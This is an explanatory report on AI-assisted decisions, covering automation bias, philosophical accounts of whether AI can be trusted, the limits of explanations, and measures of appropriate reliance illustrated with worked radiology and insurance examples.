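# Trust, explanation and responsibility in AI-assisted decisions

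## What is an AI-assisted decision, and which three problems recur?

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after receiving advice from an AI system, with the formal power to reject that advice. Doctors make such decisions when software marks a suspicious region on a scan, as do loan officers who see a computed credit risk, judges who see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and recruiters who see a ranked list of applicants. The advice may be a prediction, a recommended action, an explanation or a mixture of these.

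Philosophers, psychologists and engineers keep finding the same three problems with AI-assisted decisions. People misjudge when to follow the AI's advice, accepting it when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right. Explanations of the advice help them less than designers had hoped. When a decision causes harm, it is often unclear who should be held responsible.

### A scan, a probability score and four parties

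Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a case from radiology in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A patient's head CT scan must be checked for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). A software tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the highlighted regions, interprets the images and decides what to do, under time pressure. The patient may go untreated if the clinician misses a bleed, or undergo an unnecessary intervention if she sees one that is not there. Even a correct diagnosis can come too late.

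Four parties have a stake in what happens at that screen. The developer built and tested the tool. The institution, here a hospital, bought it, wrote the protocols for its use and decides how much time a doctor has for each scan. The doctor is the decision-maker. The patient is the affected person, who may never learn that software had a part in the diagnosis. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) uses almost the same division, taken from Langer and colleagues (developers, deployers, users and affected parties), and finds that it fits the definitions in the EU's AI Act. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) also includes regulators.

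These parties need different information. A developer wants to know where the tool fails across thousands of scans, while the doctor wants to know whether to trust its result for one particular scan. The patient may want to know why she did or did not have brain surgery.

### Advice, automation and monitoring

Hospitals can use the same software in quite different ways. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the options for mammograms, the X-ray images that doctors use to look for breast cancer. Where two radiologists normally read each image, the software can replace one of them. It can also sort the examinations beforehand by how likely cancer is, or work as a concurrent assistant, which supports the radiologist before she decides whether to flag an abnormality.

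Only the concurrent assistant advises on a decision that the radiologist still makes. Software that replaces a reader automates that reading. Sorting is less clear because the software need not recommend a conclusion about any particular image, but a list with an unusual share of cancers may change how readily the radiologist calls something suspicious, without her noticing.

Philosophers and lawyers often describe the difference by where a person stands relative to a "loop". *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) defines a human in the loop as someone who receives a recommendation and makes the final decision, and a human on the loop as someone who supervises a system that decides by itself. The supervisor learns of the system's decisions before they take effect and can step in. Under full automation, nobody has either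 role. In practice, much depends on what happens if the person does nothing, because the system's decision then goes ahead when she is on the loop, while no decision is made when she is in the loop.

Human oversight is a broader term, which Gaube and colleagues define as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. They distinguish a task layer, where people do the task, from an oversight layer, where people oversee it. In the CT example, the doctor reading the scan is in the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual change in a system's performance. The layers can overlap, since Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient as a real-time overseer. A doctor with advice on her screen can therefore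 be both user and overseer, and a legal requirement for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, may in practice fall on her.

### Reliance, explanation and responsibility

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of following advice, and trust may or may not lead to reliance. Reliance is easiest to see when the advice differs from what the person would have decided alone, because a doctor who has already spotted a bleed will agree with a correct tool whether or not she relies on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the now common terms over-reliance, for accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice.

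Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. People then miss problems that the system missed and act on problems that it wrongly reported. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a small experiment reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms, which are bulges in a vessel wall. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software wrongly flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions, though with so few readers this is weak evidence that experience protects anyone. The opposite failing is "algorithmic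 aversion", in which readers reject what the software offers. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both.

An explanation is information meant to show why the system gave a particular piece of advice. The highlighted regions on the CT scan are a simple example. Other explanations list the features that contributed most to a prediction, show similar cases, or give reasons in ordinary sentences. An explanation can be plausible and still misdescribe what produced the output.

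Responsibility can be moral or legal. Baum and colleagues are mainly interested in moral responsibility as fitting praise or blame. In this sense, a person is responsible for a decision when others can appropriately resent her or be grateful to her for it. Legal accountability concerns unlawful conduct, which a person may have to justify or be penalized for. A person can have one kind of responsibility without the other. Under strict liability, for instance, the law can make the registered keeper of a car pay for damage from its operation even if he did nothing wrong.

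Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system contributes to a bad outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *From resistance to reliance* found a similar split in interviews with 18 radiologists about AI-related errors. Nine would take full responsibility, four were unsure, and four thought developers or producers should take it, particularly where the AI works without supervision.

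### From autopilots to language models

Researchers studied misplaced reliance well before machine learning became common. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed studies of automation and sorted the ways people deal with it into four categories. "Use" is an operator's voluntary switching on or off of the machine. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of a capable machine, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate functions without regard for human performance and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

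Their point about alarms also applies to scans. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and that a tool flags 90% of the bleeds and 10% of the healthy scans. It then produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. A doctor who learns to discount the flags is right that most are false, but she may also discount one of the 18 correct ones.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines how trust contributes to failures in the use of automation. It describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take control as it crashed an Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See concluded that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the automation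 can do, rather than simply more trust.

Machine learning added a new obstacle because engineers write the rules of a conventional control program, but an artificial neural network acquires its internal settings from data. Baum and colleagues call many such systems black boxes because users can often see the inputs and outputs, but even the developers cannot follow what happens in between. This gave new urgency to explainable AI (XAI), the research field that tries to make such systems understandable. The field has older roots. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites a 1984 book on MYCIN, a rule-based expert system from Stanford, and a 1995 paper by Craven and Shavlik on extracting readable decision trees from trained networks. It also cites a retrospective on the explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

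The adviser may now be a language model, which gives its advice as text. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiologists in training received risk estimates from such a model while assessing breast images. In malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. The early-stage group also had trouble classifying malignant images when the AI was right, so part of the gap between the groups reflects skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the worry that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, making automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

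### A similar list with a different purpose

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) discusses different problems from this report's three. The first is complementarity, when a person with AI help does better than either the person or the AI alone. The second is mental models, which are people's beliefs and expectations about the AI and how to use it. The third is the design of the interaction, which covers when to show the advice and how much information to show with it.

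Steyvers and Kumar's list overlaps considerably with the difficulties above. Poor mental models lead to misplaced reliance, and explanations are part of interaction design. But they consider only "performance-related aspects", so their list leaves out the question of who answers for a decision. They do touch on the reason for asking it. If the AI is more accurate than the person, she could improve her results by always following it. Ethical and legal considerations aside, it is then hard to see why she should take part at all. Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, names one such consideration: "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable".

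### From explanation to responsibility

Many people who call for explainable AI hope it will help with both accountability and reliance. Suppose the CT tool reports a probable haemorrhage and marks the spot it based its estimate on. The doctor looks there and sees a calcium deposit, which appears bright on CT much as fresh blood does. If explanations generally let her judge the advice like this, she will follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. And since she knew what the advice was based on, others can ask her for her reasons afterwards and fairly blame her if she was careless.

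Baum and colleagues defend the link to responsibility in detail, arguing that a person often cannot be directly responsible for following a recommendation unless she has an explanation of it. Eva Schmidt, a co-author, gives a short version of the argument in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!*. A recruiter receives a recommendation to reject an applicant, with the explanation that it is based on her being a Black woman. He now knows that following it would be discrimination, and he is to blame if he follows it anyway. The AI Act reflects the earlier part of the same hope. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* describes the Act's idea of transparency as including information that enables deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately.

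Researchers have challenged every step of this argument. Schmidt's recruiter is lucky that his explanation is true and states the fault explicitly. Less helpful explanations may make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance still rose overall, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the AI presented its advice. The experimenters warn against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

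A person may also judge well but not act on that judgement. A doctor can doubt a flag but have no time to look again. Lee and See noted that time and effort affect whether an operator acts on her attitude. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that attempts to improve it had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and most appeared between 2023 and 2025, so they provide little evidence of how experts would use the stronger systems of late 2026.

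Even appropriate reliance may not be enough for responsibility. A doctor might follow a tool with an excellent record on a scan that she cannot interpret with confidence herself. Her reliance may be sensible, but if the tool is wrong, she can cite its record and cannot give a reason specific to this patient's brain. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. For example, a hospital that has a doctor review each scan but allows her only two minutes limits what she can check.

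## Can a decision aid be trusted, or only relied on?

Lee and See advise aiming for calibrated trust, which assumes that people can trust a machine. Many philosophers deny this. They think a person can rely on a decision aid to work but can trust only other people, or perhaps groups such as companies. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what developers should build when a guideline calls for "trustworthy AI", and whom a patient can hold to account when a tool fails.

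### Disappointment and betrayal

Most philosophers of trust start from a distinction between trusting and merely relying. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) illustrates it with Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying only on his habits. When we trust someone, we depend on their good will towards us, which is why they can betray us.

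Reliance can survive the loss of trust. Baier describes shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they may rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers. As a first approximation, she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Trust also usually gives the trusted person some discretion. For example, a patient who trusts a doctor with her health expects the doctor to judge how to look after it.

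Richard Holton (1994) argued that trust differs from mere reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. On his account, to trust is to rely from a "participant stance", ready to feel betrayed or grateful, as people are towards one another. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a difficulty for both philosophers: practical reasons can be reasons to rely on something, but not to trust it. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night has a good practical reason to rely on its CT tool, but this gives nobody a reason to trust the tool. This makes it puzzling how trust could be a kind of reliance.

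### The case against trusting AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI is not something anyone can trust. He disagrees with the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan breaks trust into five components. A doctor who trusts a colleague to read a scan is confident he will do it and believes he is competent. She is vulnerable if he fails, and may feel betrayed. She also thinks he has a suitable motive, either good will towards her (the affective account of trust) or a commitment to what he owes her (the normative account).

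An AI system can meet the first three conditions, but according to Ryan it cannot meet the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. A "rational" account of trust requires only that the doctor predict that the other party will perform, whatever the motive. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks the account describes reliance rather than trust.

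The answer therefore depends largely on whether confident prediction should be called trust. Ryan objects to the word on practical grounds, because talk of trustworthy machines encourages people to see them as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. He limits his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks. Current language models have a far wider range, but their greater competence only helps them meet a condition for trust that Ryan had already accepted AI could meet.

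Even without Baier's emphasis on good will, AI could not be trusted. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, notes that most theorists have given up that emphasis, partly because of Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for his professionalism. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that to trust someone is to rely on him to fulfil a commitment, but a CT tool has made no commitments either.

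Some philosophers of medicine worry that if software becomes more accurate than doctors, and doctors defer to it, a patient will depend for her diagnosis on something that cannot care about her. But she may still trust her doctor to choose a good tool and to notice when it does not suit her case, so how much the patient loses depends on how much judgement the doctor keeps.

Defenders of the phrase "trustworthy AI" can accept much of this. *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI systems and trust between people as distinct concepts that share a core, and uses trust in AI systems to capture the values that enter into a system's design and use. For example, a hospital may set its tool to miss fewer bleeds and accept more false alarms. Simply calling the tool reliable could hide that choice about what matters.

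### Trusting the people behind the tool

Perhaps people who say they trust a tool really trust its makers. Nguyen discusses Sanford Goldberg's version of this idea, in which a person who feels betrayed by her phone is really holding its manufacturer to account. The idea fits well with Ryan's concern about responsibility, since a manufacturer can make and break promises. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also denies that people trust the AI systems they use, arguing that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI.

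Nguyen doubts that trust in makers can explain everything. Developers often do not understand how the systems they have trained work internally. A climber may also have no doubts about the company that made her rope, but wonder whether the rope is still sound after years of use. Similarly, a doctor may have full confidence in a developer and still wonder whether its tool works properly with the scanner her hospital bought last month.

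### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen's own proposal allows trust in objects. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step. On firm ground, she walks while thinking of other things. Nguyen says she trusts the firm ground, and defines this kind of trust as an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. Her trust consists of two dispositions, one to accept immediately that the ground will hold and another to turn aside questions about whether it will.

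Someone can hold this attitude and still have general doubts. Nguyen imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how fallible memory is but still trusts her own, because she never questions her memory of breakfast. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could publish papers on the failure rates of her CT tool and still trust it, as long as she accepts each result without questioning it. Discovering one mistake doesn't have to end trust either. A person may catch a friend in an error about one film's cast and still believe what he says about other films.

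Nguyen thinks that people need to trust without questioning because they cannot examine everything. An experienced climber who no longer thinks about the rope can give her whole attention to the climb. A novice who keeps telling herself that the rope will hold does not yet trust it, even while her life depends on it. Holton's favourite example is the trust fall, in which people let themselves fall into the arms of others. Nguyen thinks that they do not yet have trust either, and are practising it.

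Nguyen argues that people can feel betrayed by objects because they make the objects they trust part of their own functioning, so a failed rope feels like a failed memory or a shaking hand. He does not claim that ropes deserve moral criticism, or that his account replaces those of Baier and Hawley. His conclusion is therefore largely compatible with Ryan's, because a doctor can stop questioning a tool even though it has no obligations to her.

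She may or may not be right to trust the tool this way, since from the outside her attitude looks much like automation bias. Nguyen defines this kind of trust, but we need a separate argument to establish when a tool deserves it.

### Is reliability enough?

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that moral trustworthiness would not help the user even if an AI system could have it. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls alleging that a child has been mistreated. A score above a threshold makes an investigation mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate, and she needs to tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. If a perfectly moral person replaced the tool, the screener would still not know whether the recommendation was accurate, because a moral person does not necessarily know which facts predict maltreatment.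 A report that the tool had acted from fear rather than sadness would not help her either.

Dorsch and Deroy think that moral trust is useful when there is no record of performance to judge by. You might let your partner cut your hair although she has never cut anyone's, because you know that she cares about you and will be careful. A decision aid whose developers trained and tested it on cases with known answers has such a record, so its users don't need moral trust in place of one.

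Dorsch and Deroy propose that the tool display a second number for its reliability, so the screener would know whether the system is 80% or only 20% confident that a case scores 18 out of 20. The tool could add an explanation, for instance that its confidence would fall to 20% without a parent's recent drug charges. They cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people adjust their reliance, as long as the scores matched the system's actual performance.

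According to computational reliabilism, a good record can justify belief in an output that nobody can trace. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek first developed the theory for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI. Ferrario and Loi set out the reasoning in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022). A doctor cannot survey all the steps by which an opaque algorithm reaches its result, but she is justified in believing the result if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from outside the algorithm. For example, she can compare its diagnoses with those she would have made alone. If nobody had tested the algorithm, her belief would not be justified, even if the algorithm happened to be reliable.

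Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether the doctor also needs to know how the algorithm works. They write both that more transparency is not always necessary and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi find the first claim more consistent with the theory.

### The average and the single case

Reliability is a matter of how a tool performs over many cases, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Dorsch and Deroy blur this difference when they treat the F1-score as the system's confidence in a particular classification. The F1-score combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real cases that the tool flags:

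F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Developers compute precision, recall and the F1-score over a whole set of test cases. The imaginary CT tool described earlier, with 18 correct flags, 98 false ones and 2 missed bleeds, has a precision of 0.155, a recall of 0.90 and an F1-score of 0.26. These figures are the same for all 116 flagged patients, so they cannot help the doctor find the 18 who are bleeding.

Some methods do give a separate probability for each case, including logistic regression, which the Allegheny tool uses. This is closer to what the proposal needs, but the probability still reflects only the data that the tool has. For example, parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly. Screeners can recognise these "retaliation reports", but the tool tends to rate a case as more severe when there are more allegations. It could give such a family a high score with high confidence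 and be wrong for a reason the screener can see.

The doctor's own opinion is also evidence. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 95% of skin images as cancer or not, a dermatologist correctly classifies 90%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 images, they will disagree on about 140, and the tool will be right in 95 of those. When they disagree, the tool's chance of being right is therefore about 68%, rather than 95%. A reliabilist can accept this, because 68% is the tool's reliability in the narrower class of cases where the two disagree, and would still advise the dermatologist to follow the tool unless she knows something more about the image in front of her.

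Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a tool that is more accurate on average than doctors with his level of experience. He asks for a map of the pixels that contributed most to its prediction. The pixels are far from the lesion, so he concludes that they probably have nothing to do with it and goes with his own judgement. This is a good policy only if the tool is wrong more often when the highlighted pixels are far from the lesion, which a hospital would have to test.

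### How explanations could contribute to trust

Ferrario and Loi understand trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They think it should rest on a justified belief that the tool is trustworthy, and that the tool's trustworthiness should be what caused the belief. A trained physician who seldom checks a tool because they have learned its error patterns over many uses can have this kind of trust. An enthusiast may check just as seldom because colleagues praised the tool or because its interface is pleasant, but this trust is unjustified. A careful physician may think well of the tool and still keep checking it. Someone who has never used it has good reason to check it often.

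Explanations could foster the physician's trust only if they supported her belief that the tool is reliable and so led her to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi find both implausible. Reliability is established by testing the tool on many cases, which an explanation of one output cannot replace, and studying that explanation is itself a form of monitoring.

Ferrario and Loi think explanations are more likely to justify patients' trust in medical AI than doctors' trust. A patient usually has to trust the combination of the software and the doctor using it, which they call the AI-user dyad, rather than the software alone. If explanations help the doctor reject bad advice, they make the combination more reliable and give the patient more reason to trust it. The public can then trust medical AI because some of its users still question its advice.

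Ferrario and Loi argue that a patient should base any trust in the software by itself on its test results, even if its developers used explanations to find and repair faults. Such results are scarce for the doctor and tool together, so they accept explainability as a substitute indicator of reliability. This is the weakest part of their argument. An explainable tool indicates a more reliable pair only if doctors catch more errors with it, and Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that they reason without experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not measurably help participants override wrong advice.

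### Epistemic vigilance

*Caveat Usor*, whose title means "let the user beware", applies Nguyen's account to AI but warns against trusting any system blindly. Trust should come with epistemic vigilance, which here means a disposition to temporarily suspend one's unquestioning attitude when there are signs of malfunction or unreliability. A vigilant radiologist normally accepts her tool's results, but she investigates if it marks the same spot on five scans in a row.

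A vigilant clinician responds to signs of trouble but, unlike one who monitors the tool, does not go looking for them. An active search would be incompatible with trust in Nguyen's sense. Vigilance saves her effort, but she can respond only to trouble that shows. When the tool misses a small bleed, the screen may look the same as it would for a healthy patient, and nothing prompts her to look again. To catch these misses, a hospital needs someone to check scans that raised no suspicion.

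### What trust should match

The views above lead to different ideas of calibrated trust. If Ryan is right, no amount of trust in the tool itself could be correct, and the doctor should calibrate her reliance on it instead. She can still trust the developer who reports the test results and the hospital that audits the tool. That trust is well calibrated if they are as honest and careful as she thinks.

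Dorsch and Deroy also hold that calibration concerns reliance and that a sound reliability score helps the doctor tell correct advice from incorrect. Computational reliabilism adds a reason to believe the tool's outputs, but the only further way it offers to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is to test the tool on narrower classes of cases. Researchers can measure how well people tell the two apart.

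Unquestioning trust can also be adjusted, but less finely. Nguyen holds that it comes in degrees and usually covers only certain functions, so a doctor might trust a tool with adult head scans but not with children's, if it was tested only on adults. She cannot adjust her trust to each scan by first asking whether the tool is right about it, because then she would be questioning it, so for single cases she has only her vigilance.

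Ferrario and Loi can describe calibrated trust in terms of how much a user monitors a tool, which should fall as the tool becomes more trustworthy. They add that trust can be calibrated without being warranted. A doctor who checks one result in ten because she likes the interface may happen to be checking the right number. If an update made the tool worse but didn't change the interface, she would still check one in ten, even though she should check more.

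## When is it appropriate to rely on AI advice?

The usual answer is that people should follow the AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. They measure it by giving participants cases with known answers and counting how often participants follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* still scored its participants this way in 2026.

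This count includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases because they provide no evidence about reliance.

### Two ratios

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask each participant to decide alone, then show her the AI's advice and let her revise her decision. They keep only the cases where either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both. The participant responds correctly if she switches to right advice or keeps a right decision despite wrong advice. Keeping a wrong decision despite right advice is under-reliance, and leaving a right decision for wrong advice is over-reliance.

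They compute two ratios from these outcomes, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = correct switches / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

RSR = correct refusals to switch / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

RAIR is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrects when the AI gives her correct advice. RSR is the share of incorrect advice that she rejects when her own initial answer was right. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will. People can learn to spot an AI's systematic errors, but they can't identify its random ones. If all its errors were random, a person would do best to always follow an AI that is more accurate than her on average and never follow one that is less accurate.

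Neither ratio means much without the other, because a person who never changes her mind has a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so reporting either ratio alone would have been misleading.

The same caution applies to an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people, advised by a simple text classifier, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw no explanations barely distinguished good advice from bad. Their RSR was 72%, and Schemmer and colleagues conclude that they were good at recognising wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%, so they also kept their own answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right. A person who switches at random with probability *p* has a RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*, which add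 up to 1, and these participants' ratios add up to 1.01.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if it produces complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI together get a better result than either achieves alone. They don't set a fixed target for the ratios.

### The right amount of reliance in the wrong cases

Suppose an insurance officer has to judge whether each of 1,000 claims is fraudulent, and later investigations settle every case. Alone she gets 700 right, and the AI gets 800 right. They disagree on 300 claims, and the AI is right on 200 of these while she is right on 100. They agree on the other 700 and are right on 600 of them.

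The AI also shows whether it is confident. In the disagreements, it is confident about 180 claims and correct on 150 of them. It is unsure about the other 120 and correct on only 50. If the officer follows it only when it is confident, she gets 600 + 150 + 70 = 820 right, which is better than the AI alone. Her RAIR is 150/200 = 0.75 and her RSR is 70/100 = 0.7.

Now suppose a colleague with the same record follows the AI in 180 of the 300 disagreements, as the officer does, but picks them at random. The AI is right in 120 of those 180, and he is right in 40 of the other 120, where he keeps his own answer. He gets 760 right in total, with a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4. He would have done better to follow the AI every time.

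Some common measures do not distinguish between the officer and her colleague. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The officer and her colleague both have an agreement fraction of 0.88 and a switch fraction of 0.6. Their accuracy differs in the cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, at 73% for her and 53% for him.

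To beat the AI, a person who sticks with every shared answer must overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. The officer does so rightly 70 times and wrongly 50 times, while her colleague does so rightly 40 times and wrongly 80 times. In terms of the ratios, the condition in this example is

100 × RSR > 200 × (1 − RAIR)

The numbers 100 and 200 come from how often each party is right when they disagree, so the same ratios can be good enough with one AI and too low with another. If the AI were right in 250 of the 300 disagreements, an officer with ratios of 0.75 and 0.7 would be right less often than the AI.

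*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives general conditions for complementarity, which depend on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors. It cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the two parties' overall accuracy generally cannot do better than the more accurate one. If the officer knew only that the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, she would do best to always follow it, getting 800 right. The paper also describes a "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies, where an AI's large advantage over people can discourage them from making the corrections that complementarity requires.

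### Judging the strategy rather than the outcome

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition because it judges a person by whether the advice turned out to be correct, which she could not know when she decided. The officer's policy makes the best possible use of what she can see, but it leads her to accept 30 pieces of wrong advice and reject 50 correct ones. The usual definition counts all 80 as failures of reliance. Fok and Weld call this approach "outcome-graded" and prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which compares how well the person and the AI could be expected to do.

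The usual definition can also suggest the wrong remedy. The officer's colleague does better than he would alone but worse than the AI, which suggests that he should follow the AI more. But in 160 of his 240 errors, his final answer matched wrong advice, and in only 80 did he reject correct advice. By this count, his main problem is over-reliance. According to Guo and colleagues, experimenters have found the same contradiction in their own results.

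The usual definition also counts every mistake equally. When the AI is unsure, it is right in 42% of the disagreements and the officer is right in 58%, so following it lowers her accuracy on those claims by 16 percentage points. When it is confident, it is right in 83% and she is right in 17%, so rejecting its advice lowers her accuracy by 66 points, about four times as much.

Guo and colleagues replace the definition with a comparison to an ideal decision-maker. They begin with the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

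γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

The rational baseline is the best score possible from either always following the person or always following the AI, 800 in the insurance example. The rational benchmark *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the information about the case, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. If the confidence label is the only useful information, the benchmark is 820. The difference between benchmark and baseline, Δ = 20, is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. The appropriate reliance level is the ideal decision-maker's reliance level, here 0.6. A person over-relies if her level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

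They then split a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Let *B* be her actual score and *Rm* the best score she could get while following the AI exactly as often as she does now. To find *Rm*, they rank the cases where she and the AI disagree by how much more likely the AI is to be right than she is, then follow the AI from the top of the list until they reach her reliance level.

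Reliance loss = (*R* − *Rm*) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (*Rm* − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The colleague relies on the AI at the right level, so *Rm*, the best score at his level, is 820 and his reliance loss is zero. His discrimination loss is (820 − 760)/20 = 3. If he followed the AI in only 40% of the disagreements, chosen at random, he would score 740. The best score at that level is 780, so both of his losses would be 2.

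| Policy in the 300 disagreements | Reliance level | RAIR | RSR | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 700 | 6 | 0 |
| Follow 40% at random | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 740 | 2 | 2 |
| Follow 60% at random | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 760 | 0 | 3 |
| Always follow the AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 800 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow only confident advice | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 820 | 0 | 0 |

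A discrimination loss of 3 means that the colleague loses three times as much as the combination could have gained, but this is still only 60 claims in 1,000. If the ideal decision-maker could not beat the better party, Δ would be zero and both losses would be undefined.

The word "appropriate" can mislead here too. A person who follows the AI at random gets 700 + 100γ claims right, so the colleague would improve with every increase in reliance, up to 100%. A reliance level of 0.6 is best only for someone who can tell which advice to follow. A manager who cannot teach the colleague to do that should tell him to follow the AI every time, even though Guo and colleagues would call that over-reliance.

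### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three experiments published in 2019 and 2021, before the current language models. In the earliest, Lai and Tan asked people to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by considering their judgements as well as the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity, because participants had almost no chance of achieving it.

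Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy with participants who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was lower in the group that saw the accuracy figure. They think the figure helped people see when the AI was the better judge. But the figure was the same for every review, so it could not by itself show which advice was wrong. Perhaps it encouraged participants to defer to the AI when they felt unsure of their own answer.

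Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI too often, but find that this reduced their performance very little. Participants fell short of what they could have achieved mostly because they had trouble telling when the AI was wrong, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. If this is right, lowering people's general trust in the AI would hardly have helped them, and they needed a better way to pick out its mistakes.

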